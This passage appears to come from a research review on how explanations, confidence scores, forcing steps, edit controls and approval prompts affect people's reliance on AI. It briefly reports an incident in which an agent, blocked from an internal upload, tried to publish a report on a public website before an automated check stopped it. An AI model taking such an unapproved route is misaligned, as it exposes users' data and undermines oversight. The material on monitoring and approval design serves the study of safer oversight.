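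| Feature attribution | "Weight affected this dose most, followed by age and kidney function" | Hardly, because the right dose could come with the same list |
| Counterfactual | "If the child weighed 10 kg, the dose would be 200 mg" | Only if the user already knows the rule |
| Similar examples | Three children of about 12 kg who received about 240 mg | Yes, if the screen also shows that all three had severe infections; otherwise they look like confirmation |
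| Written rationale | "At 20 mg per kg, a child of 12 kg needs 240 mg" | Yes, if the user looks up the rule, but the sum is right, which may satisfy someone in a hurry |

An explanation helps here if it includes a fact that the user can compare with something outside the tool. The rationale "this dose suits the child's weight, age and kidney function" includes no such fact. The answers in the table would also be different for a different error. For example, if the tool had misread the weight as 24 kg and displayed that figure in the feature attribution, a nurse looking at a toddler would notice at once.

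### Why explanations seemed to work

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in nearly all of these experiments the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one test with fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%. Anything that pushed people towards the AI's answer would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood the explanation.

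Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

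People who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people without it. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further on any task. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Using highlights chosen by a researcher instead of software made no significant difference, so poor highlights can't be the whole reason explanations didn't help overall.

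The exception was the book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and they learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to rely on the AI less.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that explanations often fail because people have little reason to check them when checking takes as much effort as doing the task. In their maze experiments, the AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Among 340 people, drawing the AI's path on the maze made no clear difference to overreliance on the AI in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, where finding the way alone was hardest.

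The form of the explanation mattered too. Written directions ("left, up, right") describe the same path as a drawn line, but people who got them overrelied as much as people who got no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But these explanations were unusually helpful because the researchers gave every wrong answer a path through a wall. A careful reader could always find the mistake, whereas the rationale for 240 mg contains no such visible flaw.

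Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. Mazes are ideal for such checking because following a path is much quicker than finding one. But if the AI's path crosses a wall, the user learns only that the path is wrong and still has to find out which exit is right.

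To support the claim, Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies. In five, they judged that the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, where people might have done as well with just the AI's answer and confidence. But Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the studies' results were known.

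### When one explanation does both

The same explanation can both help people judge an answer and make them too willing to accept it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people decided whether each of 12 used cars cost more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce clear errors.

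Matschak and colleagues found that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the analysis controlled for their other attitudes. But they also thought the AI was more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. The researchers found no comparable effects when the AI's advice was right.

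The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they measured attitudes with a questionnaire after the task, so the links between attitudes and switching are only correlations. Still, the result lends some support to Johnson's suggestion that people may follow an AI to share responsibility. It also means designers can't treat "I understand how it works" in a user survey as proof that an explanation helps people catch errors.

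### What explanations add on average

Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles in the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. AI advice with explanations improved people's accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with AI advice alone. If the standard deviation of people's scores is 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 is less than one extra right answer in 100. When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the 0.09 estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

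The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). The estimated gain over AI advice alone was 0.11 standard deviations for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The three types could still differ in usefulness. The estimate for counterfactuals plausibly ranges from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could do modest harm or bring a modest benefit.

An average gain in accuracy also can't show what people did with wrong advice. A gain close to zero might mean that people ignored the explanations, or that their acceptance of right and wrong advice rose about equally, as tended to happen with Bansal and colleagues' participants. Haag looked for studies of feature attribution, similar examples and counterfactuals but did not include a category for written rationales, so the meta-analysis is a poor guide to what a chatbot's explanations do.

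A tally in Raees and Papangelis's review is similarly discouraging about common explanations. It lists which methods improved appropriate reliance in the experiments they examined:

| Effect on appropriate reliance | Methods or conditions |
|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing, second opinions, deductive explanations, cognitive effort |
| None | Explanations using examples or features, showing the AI's uncertainty |
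| Negative | Difficult tasks, a poor first impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |

The tally doesn't account for effect sizes or numbers of participants, and several entries rest on a single study. Some entries, such as difficult tasks, are circumstances that a designer may not control. The most interesting entry for explanations is the deductive kind, which applies a general rule to the case, as in "At 20 mg per kg, a child of 12 kg needs 240 mg." Its advantage may be that the user can look up the rule, but only one study supports this entry.

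### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested explanations on two very different tasks. The first used visual puzzles, in which a person works out the rules behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel. In one experiment, 27 students chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer after each step. The explanation was either a rationale from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the areas that most affected an image model's answer.

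| | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. If they had been deciding whether to ask a colleague for a second look, the explanation might have stopped them.

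In a second experiment, 100 students each solved ten puzzles, either alone or with an AI that was right on six of them. Students working alone got 24.6% right. The four groups with the AI differed in what they saw beside its answer. They got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and the differences between these groups were not significant. Students could have scored 60% by copying the AI every time.

Students who saw written rationales corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group. Those who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5%, the highest. With only 20 students in each group, the differences in correction rates fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). Using the answers they had already collected, Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards that software would have got 69.5% right if it had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead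 of its second, and kept the student's answer otherwise. This rule still needs a test on new students.

The third experiment used LSAT questions and produced a very different result. Eighty students each answered ten questions with access to ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. A correction means the student chose the right answer when the AI's was wrong.

| What students saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers | Right overall |
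|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who saw the model's rationales scored above the 60% they would have got by copying every one of its answers. Persuasion alone can't explain this, because it would have made them correct fewer of the model's errors, but they corrected more. They still failed to correct 52.5% of them.

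Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written rationale suits a verbal argument better than a visual puzzle. A reader can compare each step with the wording of an LSAT question, but has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. This is plausible, but the experiments also used different models, whose rationales may have differed in quality. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT questions, where the model was often almost certain of its wrong answers. The paper gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for error correction, so one of them may be a reporting error.

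The result also complicates Fok and Weld's list, in which they class the LSAT arguments from Bansal and colleagues' experiment as not allowing verification. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that experiment, and students did worse with those explanations than with ChatGPT-5's rationales. So whether people can verify an answer may depend on how the explanation is written as well as on the task.

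### Combining explanations with confidence

The provisional design table suggested showing evidence for and against an output when confidence is low and the risk is high. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar approach but did not vary the risk. Their explanations supported only the AI's chosen answer when its confidence was high, and also supported the second most likely answer when its confidence was low.

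People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as the researchers had hoped, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues' income experiment had a similar result. When the AI was confident but wrong, the explanation contained only reasons to agree with it.

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed decisions by 242 people about loan applications and job candidates. All saw the AI's confidence. Some also saw how each fact about the applicant had affected the prediction, while others saw rules or a summary of how the model worked. When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds of a right decision, and explanations about the individual applicant raised the odds by 46% compared with more general ones.

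An explanation that merely persuaded people would have produced the same result, because agreeing with the AI is always the right decision when the AI is right. When the AI was wrong and unsure, explanations about the applicant tended to make people who dislike effortful thinking copy it less, and people who enjoy such thinking copy it more. That finding rests on only 133 decisions and narrowly reached significance (p = 0.041), so it is too weak to justify giving different users different explanations. The analysis did not cover cases where the AI was wrong and confident.

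*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic setting, a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. When a team and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence predicted which was right little better than chance.

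One question asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. The other correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87% confidence. Anyone who went by confidence would have chosen carbon, but redoing the arithmetic would have exposed the error, since boron is number 5 and fluorine is number 9, which makes the answer number 7, nitrogen. The team had already guessed nitrogen and kept its answer.

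Across the tournament, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, which were poor signs that the AI was right. Coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were better signs. Of the leading features, only the use of evidence from the question predicted both what players chose and whether the AI was right.

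Gor and colleagues did not assign the explanations at random, so they can't show that the cited clues caused the better decisions. Citing clues may be easier for an AI when the question is easy. The players were also experts who could recognise a relevant clue, and novices might not.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources can give novices something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced overreliance on a language model's wrong answers and increased appropriate reliance on its right ones. Few of the explanations that researchers have tested do both.

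Sources probably won't help if they are junk or the links are broken, as the paper acknowledges. In the antibiotic example, a link to a medical society's home page would make the dose look more trustworthy but hardly easier to check. A link to the line of the guideline that gives the dose for mild infections would let a reader spot the error in seconds. Links also help only if people open them, and in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, a diagram of the arguments made participants open them less often. If the tournament players' liking for quotations is typical, some users may accept an answer because it cites a source, without reading that source.

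*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also identifies contradictions within an explanation as a cue that an answer may be unreliable. These contradictions occur because language models don't learn to write only logically consistent text. If a rationale gives the dose as 20 mg per kilogram in one sentence and 10 in the next, a reader who knows nothing about antibiotics can see that something is wrong. A product team that edits out such contradictions without finding out which figure is right would remove a useful warning. But a rationale without contradictions may still be wrong, as the one for 240 mg is.

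### Does a rationale show how the model reached its answer?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how a model reached its output. A language model's explanation of its own answer may not be faithful. The model generates it the same way as any other text, and a reader can't tell from the wording whether the stated reasons produced the answer or are merely consistent with it.

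Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble counting the shapes in some of Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, so the researchers included the counts in its instructions. A rationale for one of those puzzles could mention the right number of shapes and give a student the impression that the model had counted them. The student might then trust the model to count correctly in the next puzzle.

People can also find an explanation convincing when it is unrelated to the model's reasoning. In Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment, a researcher wrote the arguments, partly from a test-preparation book, and a separate model chose the answers, so the arguments could not have described the model's reasoning. People who read them still did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong.

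Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to whether an explanation helps someone make a good decision. A path drawn on a maze is equally useful whether the AI found it by searching or by luck, because the user can follow it either way. Likewise, if a pharmacist confirms the patient's weight, the dosing rule and the arithmetic for a single dose, the dose is right however the tool arrived at it.

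Faithfulness matters more when the user wants to know what the tool will do next. Suppose the pharmacist reads "20 mg per kg", realises that this is the rule for severe infections, and decides to watch for doubled doses in mild ones. If the tool had in fact copied the dose from past patients of similar weight, its next error might look different, and the pharmacist might miss it while watching for doubled doses. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help users predict what a model will do and find faults in it.

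Users do best to treat a rationale as a list of claims to check. A pharmacist who has confirmed every claim behind a tool's recommended dose has good reason to give that dose, but has learned much less about whether the next recommendation will be right. A record of how often the tool's past doses were right would be a better guide to that.

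## Checks, confirmations and the power to change a result

Even a good rationale helps a pharmacist only if they read it before accepting the AI's suggested dose. Some products add a step that makes people think before they accept an output. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to catch errors in their diagnoses. A product can also ask users to confirm an action, or let them change or reverse the result. All of these take time, and some make people more willing to use an AI but don't improve their decisions.

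### Thinking before accepting

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 participants. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI, set to be right 75% of the time, listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. When it was wrong, its list left out the main source of carbohydrate, and a careful person could notice the omission by comparing the list with the photograph.

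In one design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Some participants answered without an AI.

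| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance and more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI still did much better on those meals, and the steps undid less than half of the harm. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first is better than waiting or asking.

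Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that people with forcing steps did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. Buçinca and colleagues did not report this comparison, and it depends on rounded figures, but it suggests that the steps caused some underreliance as well as reducing overreliance.

When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. The dislike was mild, though. Average ratings for wanting to use the system frequently were 3.62 with forcing steps and 3.78 without them, which was not a significant difference.

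The researchers also asked whether forcing steps mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They split participants into two halves by their scores on a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share who picked the right ingredient by similar amounts in both halves, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoyed such thinking more and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The gap was clearer when people also had to choose the best replacement. The first half improved from 2% to 11%, while the second half's rise from 3% to about 6% was not significant.

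People who enjoyed effortful thinking gained more from the forcing designs, yet they liked and trusted them less than the ordinary ones. The other half's ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who avoid effort might benefit from stricter steps and still accept them, but did not test this.

### Asking people to criticise the output

Asking users to answer first is impractical when the output is a long document, because they would have to write it themselves. A product can instead ask them to criticise what the AI wrote. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried through to the draft.

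Before giving their final verdict, one group had to state the assumptions behind at least one step of the AI's plan. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions overrelied least, and people who answered the what-if question overrelied most. No other difference in overreliance between groups was significant. The experiment therefore gives a reason to prefer asking about assumptions to asking the what-if question, but it doesn't show that either is better than a "Proceed" button.

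A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It found that people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of judging the AI's work correctly than people who had no question (an odds ratio of 0.45). But it also found the flawed plans easier to judge than the sound ones, while the unadjusted figures show the opposite. One possible explanation is that the analysis mistakenly predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones. If so, the odds ratio means that looking for assumptions improved people's judgements rather than worsening them.

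The people who answered both questions rated them most helpful but did not overrely significantly less than anyone else, so users' opinions alone would not have shown whether the questions worked. In separate interviews with 12 people, one described the what-if question as "more mental work than I expected".

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six interfaces for choosing meals to manage diabetes, with 18 people using each. Participants answered every question alone, then saw the AI's answer, then one of six additions. Two of these required reflection. One asked people to enter their own confidence and estimate the AI's, and the other asked them questions about the AI's suggestion. Neither significantly improved accuracy, but displaying the AI's confidence did.

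The paper suggests that the reflective steps may have lowered performance, but it reports no significant fall, and the groups were small. It also contradicts itself on whether the questions improve or reduce people's ability to follow right suggestions and reject wrong ones.

The counts of how people changed their answers are more informative. Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the AI's answer. They switched in 94 of 203 cases (46%) when they were right and the AI was wrong, and in 200 of 481 cases (42%) when they were wrong and the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues' measures, RAIR and RSR, add up to slightly less than 1 here, so there is no sign that people could tell good advice from bad. Answering first let people compare their answer with the AI's, but it gave them no way to decide which was right.

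Some errors were easy to see once people looked. One participant noticed that the AI had detected pizza on a plate that had none, and wanted to choose the other meal.

### Adding a check only when it may help

Because forcing steps take effort and can make people reject good advice, Buçinca and colleagues propose using them only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Their own results give a rough idea of which cases those are. Forcing steps gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and seem to have lost about 5 when it was right. If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the steps raise accuracy when

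19e > 5(1 − e)

which means when e is above about 21%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same steps would gain about one right answer in every 100 decisions and lose almost five.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong suggestion does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the left side becomes 190e, and the steps are worthwhile whenever more than about 3% of suggestions are wrong. The exact numbers apply at most to choosing ingredients, but as with the action threshold, a smaller chance of error justifies a check when a mistake would do more harm.

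An adaptive product could therefore ask a pharmacist to work out the dose first when the tool's confidence is low or the drug is dangerous, and show the dose immediately otherwise. Relying on confidence alone would fail with a model as overconfident as GPT-5.6-sol was in Sánchez's audit. There, a check that appeared only when confidence was below 90% would have missed every error the model made when given only the relevant documents. Always asking for a check on dangerous drugs avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

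There is little direct evidence for adaptive checks. The closest tests are of Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations, which did not significantly improve accuracy, and of Cohen and colleagues' rule for combining answers, which nobody has tried on new students. An adaptive check could create a new kind of overreliance if users conclude that an output without a check must be right. A trial would therefore need to measure errors both when a check appeared and when none did.

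### Letting people change the result

A check asks the user to think about an output, while an edit button lets them change it. People often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested how much being able to change its output matters to them. Participants predicted how well American high school students had done in a maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject. They could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, and knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned them more money.

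In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The second study, with 816 people, tested how much freedom people needed to change the model's forecasts. 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5, and 68% by up to 2. A change of two percentiles can do very little about an average error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the ability to correct it. People who could change a forecast by up to 10 percentiles changed it by only 5 on average.

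In the third study, 818 people made ten forecasts with an assigned method, learned how accurate they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Some could choose to change the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and others could choose to change them freely.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model's forecasts, changed freely | 20.3 |
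| Model's forecasts, changed by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.2 |

People who made limited changes to the forecasts did better than people who changed them freely, but not significantly better than people who left them alone. Participants chose their own methods, so some of the differences in the table may reflect who chose each method. However, the researchers randomly assigned people the option of limited or free changes, and those offered limited changes did better overall. In the first round, when nobody had a choice, the model's unchanged forecasts were significantly more accurate than forecasts that people changed freely.

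In these studies, letting people edit the model's forecasts improved results because it persuaded them to use a model that was better than they were. The edits themselves contributed little or made the forecasts worse. Dietvorst and colleagues accept this drawback to get people to use the model at all.

After the first round, people who could change the forecasts were more satisfied than those who could not, and they were equally satisfied whether or not their changes were limited. Both designs would therefore do well in a satisfaction survey, although one led to larger errors.

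### When a change improves the decision

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same forecasting task, but its 292 participants chose between equally accurate forecasts from an algorithm and from another person, so choosing the algorithm gave no advantage. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the forecast as it was, and about 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. They also felt more confident in the result when they could adjust the forecast.

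But their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate on average. They were also less likely to adjust the forecasts with the largest errors, and tended to change those forecasts by less when they did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if human review caught the worst mistakes, as many laws on human oversight assume.

Participants in both experiments had the same nine facts as the algorithm, so they had little basis for correcting it. Those in Sele and Chugunova's experiment also received no feedback. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large changes may improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. In the earlier antibiotic example, a pharmacist who knows that the infection is mild can correct the tool's dose from 240 mg to 120 mg.

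A limit on edits would be dangerous here. If the tool allowed changes of only 10%, the lowest dose the pharmacist could enter would be 216 mg. Tight limits suit a system when its users can rarely improve on its results and mistakes do little harm. For drug doses, a better design might allow any change but ask for a reason for large ones, or pass them to a second pharmacist. A second reviewer is useful only if they know more or have more time to check. If the tool sent every dose to the same senior pharmacist, that person would soon have no time to check any of them.

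Seeing a model's number first seems to keep people close to it. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecast and could change it freely ended up about 8 percentiles away from it on average. People in the group that could not change the model's forecasts all made their own without seeing the model's, and ended up about 19 percentiles away. Staying close helps when the model's number is good, but a doctor who leaves a suggested dose unchanged has not necessarily reached the same answer independently.

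A product team can measure how its edit button affects accuracy by comparing outputs before and after users edit them. The team can't tell from the number of edits alone whether users are correcting errors or introducing them.

### How often people approve prompts

An AI agent carries out tasks, such as deleting files or sending messages, instead of only answering questions. The usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file change or command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

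Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. Plans may get more scrutiny because they appear less often, but users may also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a different approach.

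A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of commands are safe, a careful user should approve 97% of them. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work, during which it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

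The fall from 17% to 5% fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They were in a test environment with none of their own code to lose, so people might be more careful on real projects. Anthropic also published the results to justify a change to its own product.

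Some users avoid prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. Setting limits in advance can spare users many prompts, but someone who writes a rule to stop the interruptions may not think about everything it permits.

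### What frequent prompts cost

Asking users to approve everything can protect them less than asking about a few things. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and four of the requests are dangerous. If reading a request properly takes 20 seconds, reading them all takes 67 minutes. A user who spends ten minutes can read 30. If nothing marks the dangerous requests, those 30 will include 0.6 dangerous ones on average, so on many days the user will read none of them.

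Now suppose the product asks about only 20 requests, which include three of the four dangerous ones. The user can read all 20 in less than seven minutes and will see those three, but the fourth goes through unseen because the product doesn't ask about it. Users can also see a dangerous request and not recognise it as dangerous, as Anthropic's testers showed. A prompt that names the files an agent is about to delete gives the user something to check, while one that shows only a line of code may not.

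Claude Code's auto mode uses an automated check that generally lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking for approval. In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and small teams.

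Results from real use are less certain. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not assigned to the modes at random, and people who choose auto mode may give the agent different work. The automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic advises people to review high-risk changes to live systems themselves.

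One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* divides the work similarly. He uses auto mode for all his own programming because he doesn't want to "click approve all the time". When Claude Code reviews a colleague's proposed changes on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review, because other people would have to deal with a mistake. He has time to do this because he isn't also approving every routine command.

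### Undo for what users can reverse

If the user can reverse an action easily, the product may not need to ask at all. As before, let p be the probability that the AI is right and k the cost of a check, and let u be the cost of undoing a mistake, including any harm done in the meantime. If users notice mistakes as often afterwards as they would beforehand, undo costs less than confirmation when

k > (1 − p)u

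Suppose an agent tidies an inbox by moving 1,000 emails to the bin, and 20 of them should have stayed. Confirming every move at 3 seconds each takes 50 minutes, while restoring the 20 emails at 30 seconds each takes 10 minutes. The user might also miss most of the errors when confirming. If they caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, about 17 of the 20 emails would still end up in the bin.

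Undo works only if the user notices the mistake in time. A user may not miss a deleted email until weeks later, when the bin is empty. The product therefore needs to list what the agent removed and keep it long enough for someone to look. The case for undo rests more on reasoning than on experiments, so a team that replaces confirmation prompts with undo should measure how many mistakes users find while they can still reverse them.

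Whether an action is reversible can depend on the circumstances. One common programming command discards recent changes to code, which is destructive unless there is a saved copy. Claude Code's automated check checks for one before allowing the command. Reversibility can also depend on where information is sent. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The automated check blocked this and asked the user what to do. Deleting the report later might not have helped, because strangers could already have copied it.

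The table applies this reasoning to agents that delete, send and buy things. Like the earlier table of designs, it is a set of suggestions to test.

| Action | Can the user reverse it? | What the product could do |
|---|---|---|
| Move a file to the bin | Yes, until the bin is emptied | Act without asking, offer "Undo" and list what it moved |
| Delete a file permanently | No, unless there is another copy | Ask first, and name the file |
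| Send a message | Not once someone has read it | Wait a minute so that the user can cancel, and ask first if the recipient is new |
| Buy something | Sometimes, for a fee | Buy within a spending limit that the user has set, and otherwise ask, showing the seller, the total and the terms for returns |

Waiting a minute before sending a message gives the user time to cancel an action that would otherwise be irreversible. Nobody can undo a dose after the patient has swallowed it, so a hospital could similarly hold drug orders in a queue where a pharmacist can cancel them. The tool could place an order without asking and request confirmation only just before a nurse gives the drug. That prompt should show the patient's weight and the dosing rule next to the dose.

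## Learning from outcomes and recovering from errors

A pharmacist who confirms a dose suggested by an AI tool may never find out whether it was right, and the tool's developers may not either. Two kinds of feedback can help. Users who see outcomes learn how often the AI is right, which can change how much they rely on its next output. Users can also send corrections and ratings to the developers, who can use them as training data to change the tool's outputs. But such changes can make what users learned from earlier outcomes out of date. A pharmacist who has learned to distrust the tool's doses for infants will start rejecting correct ones if an update fixes the problem and nobody tells them.

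### Learning what a confidence score means

Without help, few people notice that an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people could learn to correct for this when they were told immediately whether the AI was right. The 200 participants each made 50 judgements. Each time, they watched coloured dots move for one second, saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so only the confidence score could help participants judge. The AI was right half the time, and participants earned one cent for each correct judgement.

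The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the AI:

| The AI's confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence signalled an error | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, when they were accepting 92% of its right ones. They had learned to use the scores to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Reversed scores were much harder to learn from. In that group, 44% of people failed to learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Failing meant getting no more than 60% of the last 20 judgements right. On average, those who failed ended up ignoring the score instead of inverting it.

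Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If c is the confidence that the AI states and v is the probability that the person gives to the AI being right, then

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The logarithms are natural ones, and each side is on a scale called log-odds, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The number b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly they respond to the score. After each outcome, with g as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, both numbers change in proportion to how surprised the person was:

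new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w set how far one surprise moves each number, and they differ for right and wrong answers.

Suppose a person starts with the average values that Li and Steyvers estimated, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, and the AI states 90% confidence. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, so the right-hand side is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which means that the person thinks the AI is 89% likely to be right. It turns out to be wrong, so g − v = −0.89. For errors by the overconfident AI, the estimated learning rates were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w:

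- new b = 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19
- new w = 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59

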